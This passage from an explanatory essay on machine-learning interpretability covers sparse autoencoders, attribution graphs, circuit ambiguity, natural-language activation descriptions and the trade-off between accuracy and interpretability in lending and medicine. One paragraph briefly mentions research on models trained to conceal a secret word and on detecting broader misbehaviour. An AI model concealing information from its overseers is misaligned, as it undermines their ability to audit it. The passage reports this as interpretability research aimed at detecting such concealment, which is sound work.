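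The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. If a feature with a strength of 2 would reduce the squared error by 3, using it lowers the total loss at $\lambda = 1$, where its penalty is 2, but raises the loss at $\lambda = 2$, where its penalty is 4. Raising $\lambda$ therefore makes the reconstruction easier to read but less accurate. Some newer versions instead fix the number of active features.

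Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One of them rewrote the 2,304 numbers at a middle layer using a dictionary of 73,728 features, with about 160 active per token, and explained 85% of the variance in the activations. Even with the other 15% unexplained, a prompt of 100 tokens produces about 16,000 feature activations at a single layer, too many for anyone to read. Allowing fewer active features per token would make the result easier to read but the reconstruction less accurate.

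A person or a language model labels a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most, which can lead to systematic errors. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" but doesn't activate for the word "short", because a more specific feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Someone who used the general feature to detect words starting with S would miss "short".

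### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point but not how the network produced them. Cross-layer transcoders address this by imitating the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately between attention steps. They read sparse features from the input to one block and use them to predict the output of that block and later ones. Researchers can then build a more readable replacement model and trace how it handles one prompt, which is how Anthropic found the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition. The procedure has four steps:

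1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the factors it uses to rescale activations.
2. Run the model again with transcoder features in place of the feed-forward blocks, holding the recorded values fixed.
3. At each layer, add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder missed.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, and draw the strongest contributions as an attribution graph.

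With attention and rescaling fixed, one feature's contribution to another is its strength times the weight of the link between them. If a "late payments" feature has a strength of 2 and its link to a "credit risk" feature has a weight of 0.4, it contributes 0.8.

The error terms make the replacement match the original model exactly on that prompt but, as with Steerling-8B's residual, this isn't evidence that the features are right. When researchers replaced the blocks of an 18-layer model without error terms, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts. The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't show why the model attended to one word and not another, and it may wrongly predict the effect of any change that shifts the model's attention.

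### What the readable version misses

The simplest measure of faithfulness is how much performance survives when the readable version replaces the original. Barez and colleagues define loss recovery as

$$\frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

where the ablated loss comes from replacing the activations with zeros, averages or noise. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the ablated loss is 8.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.3. Loss recovery is then 95%, which sounds excellent. But the loss has risen by 15%, and on the scaling curve that Madsen and colleagues fitted to ordinary next-token models, that is the difference made by about ten times as much computing power. High recovery can therefore hide a large loss of capability, because knocking out a whole layer is such a low bar.

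Another measure is the share of the activations, or of the links in a graph, that falls into the error terms. The Gemma autoencoder left 15% of the variance at one layer unexplained. A small share is reassuring only if the missing part doesn't matter for the behaviour being studied, and a rare but dangerous behaviour could depend on features that contribute little to average reconstruction.

The most direct measure compares the effect a graph predicts for removing a feature with the actual effect in the original model. The score is the correlation between the two across many prompts. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting all of this, along with stability and the results of tests with people. They add that the field still has no standard protocol, and that studies often present selected examples and omit simple baselines.

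### Random features that score nearly as well

Korznikov and colleagues built such baselines. They first tested whether sparse autoencoders can recover known features. They generated artificial activations of 100 numbers, each combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When every feature was equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions (BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7–9%, nearly all of them common features.

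Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for these models the team compared trained autoencoders with ones in which they had frozen one part at random values, either the directions used to rebuild activations or the detectors that decide when a feature is active. In a milder version, training could adjust the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The table shows average results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B.

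| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Detectors random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection measures how accurately the single most relevant feature predicts a concept, such as positive sentiment. Guessing scores 0.5. With tens of thousands of random features, some will match any given concept by luck. Causal editing tests whether changing a few features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The near-random version also scored almost the same when written labels were used to predict when its features were active, at 0.88 compared with 0.90.

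This seriously undermines the usual benchmarks, but the "random" versions are not all equally random. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Fully random directions score 0.55, which is barely better. The version that matches the trained autoencoder is the least random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature, which leaves plenty of room to learn. But when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, causal editing only fell to 0.68 and concept detection to 0.64. Across all their models and layers, trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in every comparison, and did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on the other two measures. Training helps, but a good score doesn't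 show that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

A separate reason for doubt is that the features autoencoders find are unstable. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary, which is consistent with the artificial test. The researchers advise treating an autoencoder's dictionary of features as one valid approximate description of the network, not as its true features.

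### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard tests for circuits would at least single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to check every possibility. One network computed whether exactly one of two inputs is true. A lender might use this rule to send applicants with either late payments or debt, but not both, to a human reviewer. A network could compute the rule in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one problem is present and that both are not, or it could check separately for late payments without debt and for debt without late payments.

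The team looked for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, and found 85 that made no errors. They then counted how many ways the neurons in each of these circuits could be read as logic gates while staying consistent with the activations, and found 536 on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could stand for the steps of each. They tested each match with an interchange intervention, which sets one step of the algorithm to the value it would have for another input, copies in the network's matching activations for that input, and checks that both then give the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to assign their steps to neurons.

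As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in this size experiment had exactly one valid reading. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of readings, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

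How much this matters depends on how the explanation is used. A lender who only wants to predict or change the network's behaviour could use any explanation that passes the tests. But an auditor who says "the network works like this" is claiming more than these tests can support. Stricter tests would help. The circuit search required only that a part could do the task alone. Gao and colleagues also checked that their sparse transformers failed without the part. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for everything an explanation leaves out. They acknowledge that they studied toy networks, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why.

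### An explanation that survives intervention

Some explanations have held up well, which is a reason not to dismiss the whole approach. The best known explains how transformers continue repeated text. Given "A B C A B", a language model tends to predict C. In a small transformer with two layers and only attention heads, researchers traced this to a pair of heads. One copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C records that B came before it. At the second B, the other head, called an induction head, attends to the position that follows the earlier B and makes the token there, C, more likely.

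There is evidence for this account beyond its plausibility. It predicts that the model will copy whatever followed the earlier token, even in sequences of arbitrary tokens, and ablating the heads harms the model's ability to learn from its prompt. Induction heads also appear abruptly during training, just as that ability improves sharply. In larger models the mechanism is more complicated and spreads over more components, so the two-head account describes the principle better than the details.

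### Describing activations in words

Labelled features still leave the reader to piece together an interpretation, so some researchers train a language model to describe activations in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic with two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a description $t$ of an activation $h$, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

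$$\|h - \text{reconstruction}(t)\|^2$$

Both copies first learn from Claude-written summaries of the text that produced each activation. After the main training, the reconstructor's output, based on the descriptions, accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the test doesn't depend on whether the description explains anything. For example, a description that only quoted the last few words of the prompt could help recover an activation without giving any reason for the model's behaviour. An Alignment Forum post, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, tests how far descriptions can stray from the truth and still reconstruct activations accurately. The researchers trained one autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and started another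 from deliberately bad summaries. The two autoencoders explained 70% and 68% of the variance, but only 7.6% of the first one's claims and 0.7% of the second one's were plausible given the text. The normal version's share had fallen from 21% at the start of training. Anthropic's version for the larger Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, but the post still rates just 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details as plausible.

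Researchers detect these inventions by comparing the description with the prompt. For example, a description that mentions a king is wrong if the prompt doesn't mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) adapts both signs of reliability for sparse autoencoders.

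Better training can also reduce invented claims. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trains the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of predicting a single one. This slows the growth of unsupported claims while keeping the descriptions useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. This worked when they did it briefly at the end of training, but doing it throughout made the descriptions vague.

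Checking a description against the prompt doesn't test its claims about the model, which are the interesting ones. Bazzani and Mossing therefore built tests with known answers. In one, they gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. They removed the misleading square to learn whether it had caused the model's mistake, and asked another language model to judge the same thing from a description of the activations. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method raised it. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They also cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several methods based on activations, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript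 at predicting whether an edit would change a model's behaviour.

The descriptions did better at revealing information the model wouldn't report. Qwen3-8B could usually identify an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. As with a probe, this shows that the activations contained the information, but not that the model used it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to testing use. It examines models that developers had trained to conceal a secret word. Describing how each model's activations differed from the original model's revealed the word in most cases. But the method was worse than the best alternatives at detecting whether training had made a model misbehave more broadly.

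Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a description by intervening on the network. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the next with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the network. The poem then switched to the new rhyme in about half the attempts, and some of those poems were garbled. The result is still good evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

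In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, so the team checked the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in a foreign language. The faulty data exist whether or not the descriptions were faithful, so even an unreliable description can be useful to an investigator who treats it as a lead and can check it. A loan applicant given such a description as the reason for a rejection could not check it.

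## When is interpretability worth a loss of accuracy?

An interpretable model is easy to recommend when it predicts as well as any black box. When it is less accurate, a lender using it turns away more customers who would have repaid, and a hospital sends home more patients who should have stayed. Interpretability is worth the loss of accuracy only if its benefits outweigh these harms. People disagree about whether they do, partly because they value different things and partly because they disagree about facts, such as whether doctors make better decisions with a model they can follow.

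### The case for accuracy

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, posed the problem as a choice between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of its patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Banning the AI surgeon for being opaque would leave ten more patients in every hundred uncured. Hinton had already opposed legally requiring AI systems to explain themselves in a 2018 interview quoted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*.

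The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has never required explanations of this kind. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) describe and dispute his view in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients will offset the risk.

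Medical history gives this view some support, because convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

Grote calls this reasoning a consistency argument because it holds models to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. Ghassemi and colleagues similarly prefer thorough validation to explanations. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* warns that transparent models may win doctors' trust in the short term but get in the way of improving health care. It argues that developers should give up predictive power only if they have a better reason than an institution's bias against new methods.

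The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, because a drug trial measures whether patients get better, while most tests of a model measure whether its predictions match past records. Hatherley and colleagues stress this gap between accuracy and patients' health. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would have passed a test on hospital records but failed a trial in which its predictions determined who was sent home. A network for reading X-rays can also do much worse at a new hospital, while a pill contains the same chemical everywhere. The comparison therefore supports using opaque models that have done well in trials, but few have had to meet that standard. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) also argues that the analogy is misguided and that developers should decide case by case whether to accept lower performance.

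Hinton's example avoids this objection by assuming a cure rate instead of a score on past records. But a real patient would have to ask whether the 90% applies to them. Suppose it comes from another hospital, and there is a chance $p$ that the AI surgeon would cure only 60% of patients at theirs. The expected cure rate is then $90 - 30p$ percent, so the patient should still choose the AI over the human surgeon, who cures 80%, unless $p$ is more than one third. If the patient has serious doubts, a trial at their hospital would probably do more to settle them than an explanation of how the system works.

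### The case for interpretable models

Rudin and colleagues take the opposite view, that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models "if possible", and not black boxes with explanations attached. They say Hinton's dilemma disappears once somebody builds an interpretable robotic surgeon. They see no reason it would be worse than an opaque one, since interpretable networks have done well on difficult image benchmarks. This seems too optimistic, because those networks mostly make only a last step readable, which is far from letting a person follow a surgeon's every decision.

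The words "if possible" don't specify how much accuracy to give up. Rudin has proposed two laws, neither of which would require giving up accuracy. The first would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

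The first proposal would probably rule out fewer black boxes today than when Rudin made it. Tabular foundation models now outperform the best interpretable models on benchmarks, so a lender could more often show that no interpretable model quite matches its black box. The reporting rule would still be useful because it would show whether the black box was more accurate by 5 percentage points or by 0.1.

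Rudin's better arguments for accepting a small loss concern how models perform in use. COMPAS, the score for reoffending, requires staff to enter more than 130 facts about a person. If they get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$$

With five entries it would be about 5%. Many mistakes won't change the score, but some have affected bail decisions. An accuracy test on clean records wouldn't include any of these mistakes.

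People may also need to combine a score with information the model doesn't have. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Judges who can read the formula can see what is missing and allow for it, while others may count the crime twice or not at all. A company that sells a secret model also has less reason to be careful, because it profits from the secrecy while the prisoner is harmed by a wrong prediction.

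Interpretability can also lead to discoveries. The 2026 conference talk version of *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* describes a black box that predicted breast cancer from mammograms years in advance. Rudin's team found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts, which researchers hadn't recognised as a predictor. They then used this asymmetry to build a much simpler model, which performed nearly as well. For a small loss of accuracy, doctors gained a sign that they could test and understand. But the team found the asymmetry by studying the black box, so an opaque model can be a good place to start.

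Hatherley and colleagues argue, more practically, that an accurate model helps nobody if doctors refuse to use it. Suppose a black box is right 90% of the time, but half the doctors ignore it and are right 80% of the time on their own. Overall accuracy is then 85%, so an interpretable model that is right 88% of the time would do better if every doctor used it. On this view, even if doctors' preference for interpretability is a prejudice, designers may have to accommodate it.

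That depends on whether doctors actually refuse, and the evidence is mixed. In *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024), an interview study about software that reads heart tracings, most clinicians did not particularly want to understand the algorithm as long as it was highly accurate. Some wanted to know its weaknesses, or to be able to reassure patients that they understood their machines. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite a study of citizens' juries in which people were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other areas.

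Hatherley and colleagues describe interviews with pathologists, some of whom expected the AI only to point out suspicious areas that they would examine anyway. One said that it "doesn't have to be very accurate". Such a user may benefit more from knowing why the software picked out an area than from a few more points of accuracy, although areas it misses could still be a problem.

### Do machines face a higher standard than people?

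Defenders of black boxes often reply that human minds are opaque too. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and others, who observe that people are often wrong about their real motives and invent reasons afterwards. Some clinicians in the heart-tracing study said much the same about themselves, and one described relying on "a bit of instinct and gut". If patients accept opaque reasoning from a doctor, it may seem unfair to reject it in a machine.

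Lipton thinks the claim that humans can't explain themselves goes too far, because the people who make it still ask others for reasons. Conference speakers can explain why they submitted a paper and how they expected this to lead to a trip to California. Their explanations may be incomplete or even dishonest, but the speakers draw on broad knowledge of how the world works. A linear model has no such knowledge, though anyone can see its weights. People and linear models are interpretable in nearly opposite senses, so showing that a person lacks one kind of interpretability doesn't show that they lack the other.

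It is also reasonable to demand more evidence about a model than about a person, because that evidence is so much easier to collect. Researchers can give a model thousands of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. They could hardly do that with a loan officer, who would get tired and soon notice the pattern.

A fault in a widely used model also does more damage than the same fault in one employee. If one of a bank's hundred loan officers unfairly rejects everyone from a certain postcode, and the bank assigns cases at random, about 1% of applicants from there suffer. A model with the same fault that made every decision would reject all of them. This justifies checking the model more carefully than any one employee, though the check could test its decisions without reading its weights.

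The charge of a double standard is a valid argument against banning all opaque models. It is weaker when a developer is choosing between two models, because the opacity of human minds is no reason to prefer the more opaque one.

### Do people decide better with models they can follow?

Experiments can test whether interpretability helps people follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. They saw a model with either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The predictions were identical in every group, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the number of features or the visibility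 of the weights.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. The results were:

- People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions.
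- They didn't follow it more closely than other people followed the eight-feature black box, although following it would have helped, since the model was more accurate than they were.
- People who could see the weights were less likely to correct the two bad predictions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the strange layouts. In their last experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out that these apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. It had also shrunk in an experiment where people made their own estimate before they saw the model. A lender could easily do both by flagging unusual applications and asking loan officers for a judgement before showing them the score.

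The participants were members of the public, and those in the first experiment were paid $2.50 regardless of how well they did. The study also tested a different use of interpretability from the pneumonia case, where experts checked a whole model for faults before any hospital relied on it. These experiments are strong evidence against assuming that visible weights help everyday users, but they don't show that expert review fails.

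*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked at explanations of single predictions. Earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. But in those studies the AI performed much better than the people, and would have done better alone than the two did together. The table shows some of the results the paper collected. The house price results come from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

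| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% right | 87.0% right | 74.6% right |
| Predicting income category | 65% right | 75% right | 73% right |
| Judging nutrition | 46% right | 75% right | 74% right |
| Estimating house prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 average error | $232,000 average error |

When an AI is more accurate than the people using it, an explanation could improve their accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues wanted to find out whether explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes, so they selected examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They had 1,626 people judge beer or book reviews, or answer law school admission questions.

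People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone in every version of the experiment. But explanations brought no significant improvement over showing how confident the AI was. They made people more likely to accept its recommendation whether or not it was correct, and the resulting gains and losses can cancel out. For example, suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. If explanations raise people's accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right and lower it by 8 points when it is wrong, the net effect is $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 8 = 0$.

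One possible reason is a false impression of understanding a black box better, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. But unfaithful explanations can't be the whole problem. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was a logistic regression, and the explanations highlighted the words that its own weights made most influential. People still relied on it more when it was wrong. Highlighting evidence for both possible answers reduced this tendency, but people were less accurate overall than when they saw evidence only for the AI's answer.

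Jabbour and colleagues found a similar problem in 2023 when they asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, which should have exposed the bias, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the small improvement over predictions alone could have been due to chance.

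More recent medical research has done little to fill the gap. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a 2026 systematic review, found that studies seldom measured how explanations affected clinicians, and it warns against assuming that a technically interpretable model improves trust or use. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, recommends comparing people with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. It also recommends measuring time and workload, which would matter greatly in an emergency department.

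Together, the experiments weaken the argument for giving up accuracy so that users can catch mistakes as they work. The case for interpretability has to rest more on finding faults before a model is in use, letting people dispute decisions, or reducing errors in the data people enter.

### What does the law require?

Some rules give people a right to an explanation even if it doesn't improve anyone's decisions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* suggests that, to be useful, such an explanation should make claims that can be proven false and give the person a way to contest the decision if they are. A statement that an applicant "did not meet our criteria" is too vague to do either.

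The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely only on automated processing and have serious effects on a person. Rudin pointed out that it wasn't clear whether an explanation under these rules had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

The EU's Court of Justice partly answered this question in February 2025, in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. The customer must be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which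 then weighs the two sides' interests.

The words "actually applied" suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation would break the rules. But the court didn't require an interpretable model. It suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result, which a lender can find out by rerunning a black box with altered data.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk uses of AI, including credit scoring, a separate right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A lender could meet this requirement without describing the model's calculation in detail. The Act as adopted in 2024 scheduled the right to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, so the date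 that applies to lenders may have changed.

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people to the specific main reasons a lender refused them credit. Its official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. It also says the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough.

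The commentary also allows lenders to choose these reasons in different ways. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. As with Shapley values, the choice of comparison group can change which factors rank highest. Two lenders with the same model could therefore give the same applicant different reasons and both comply.

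These rules put some pressure on lenders to use models they can explain accurately, but they don't specify how much accuracy to give up.

### A break-even calculation

A lender can estimate how much accuracy it should be willing to lose by comparing the extra errors with the harm that inspection might prevent. Suppose it makes $N$ decisions a year and an interpretable model would get an extra share $g$ of them wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that the data would teach either model some serious fault, and $H$ the number of extra errors the fault would cause in a year. If the lender's chance of catching the fault before deployment is $q$ with the interpretable model and $r$ with the black box, the interpretable model is the better choice when

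$$p\,(q-r)\,H > N g$$

In this invented example, a lender makes 10,000 decisions a year and would lose one percentage point of accuracy by using an interpretable model, and so make 100 extra errors a year. There is a 20% chance of a fault that would cause 1,000 errors a year. Testing alone would catch the fault 30% of the time, and testing plus inspection of an interpretable model would catch it 80% of the time. Interpretability would therefore prevent an average of $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 100$ errors a year, which offsets the 100 extra errors.

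The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes.

| Change | Errors prevented | Extra errors | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | Equal |
| Accuracy loss is 0.2 points | 100 | 20 | Interpretable |
| Accuracy loss is 3 points | 100 | 300 | Black box |
| Testing alone catches 70% of faults | 20 | 100 | Black box |
| Inspection and testing catch only 50% | 40 | 100 | Black box |
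| Each error from the fault does five times the harm | Equivalent to 500 | 100 | Interpretable |

The accuracy loss is the easiest of these numbers to measure, since a developer can train both kinds of model and compare them. The chance of a hidden fault is much harder to estimate. The pneumonia and X-ray cases show that serious faults occur, but not how common they are, because researchers write up the cases where they find something.

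The benefit of inspection is uncertain too. If nobody with the right expertise reads the model, $q$ equals $r$ and the lender gives up accuracy for nothing. The lender may also discover a fault without inspecting the model. If customers' complaints would reveal it within six months, the fault causes half as many errors, and the most accuracy the lender should give up also falls by half.

Counting every error equally can also be misleading. The 100 extra errors from a less accurate model may be spread across all applicants, while a hidden fault may repeatedly harm one group. The last row of the table accounts for this by giving some errors more weight, but people will disagree about how much.

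The formula also leaves out the option of training an interpretable model only to inspect the data, fixing whatever looks wrong and then using the black box. This catches some faults without reducing accuracy, but it can miss others, as the readable rules did in the 1990s pneumonia project.

### Conditions that favour each choice

A black box is easiest to defend when a person can check each result with little effort. In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin accepts this use, for example in software that outlines organs in medical images, since a person can correct the outlines afterwards. She also accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, as in advertising. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* applies the argument about checking results to diagnosis and compares such software to a spelling checker. The software may suggest a disease the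 doctor hadn't considered, which the doctor can then independently confirm or reject.

The comparison works only if the doctor checks. A misspelled word is obvious once somebody points it out, but a wrong diagnosis may not be. In the experiments people often accepted bad advice, so a hospital that relies on doctors to catch errors should measure how many they catch.

A black box also makes sense when it is much more accurate and its users can measure the outcomes they care about. Suppose a trial shows that patients do better with it, in hospitals like the one that will use it, and staff continue to monitor the results. If the hospital refused to use it because nobody understands how it reaches its answers, more patients would die, and the benefit would be fairly speculative. Waiting for explanations can also do harm. Clinicians in the heart-tracing study pointed out that in an emergency they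 have no time to consider how the software reached its answer.

The case for an interpretable model is strongest when the available data can't reveal the most worrying faults, as with the asthma pattern, and nobody can collect better data ethically or in time. A small loss of accuracy on that data is then a poor reason to reject the model, because the accuracy score doesn't account for those faults.

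Sometimes the reasons matter as much as the decision. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses disputes about withdrawing treatment that doctors consider hopeless. Families often object because nobody has been open about whether doctors want to stop because the treatment won't work or because resources are scarce. A black box that predicts survival more accurately would help with part of the decision, but it might make the dispute worse if doctors couldn't explain the prediction. Loan applicants have a similar but weaker claim to an explanation, since a reason they can check gives them a chance to correct a mistake.

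Developers can't yet choose to make a large language model interpretable. Rudin told AIhub that nobody knows how to do it, or even what interpretability would mean for these models. Anyone who wants to use one for a high-stakes decision has to judge whether testing and human checks are good enough and, if they aren't, use a different kind of model or leave the decision to a person. A lender with loan records in a table can also use an explainable boosting machine and measure how much accuracy is lost.
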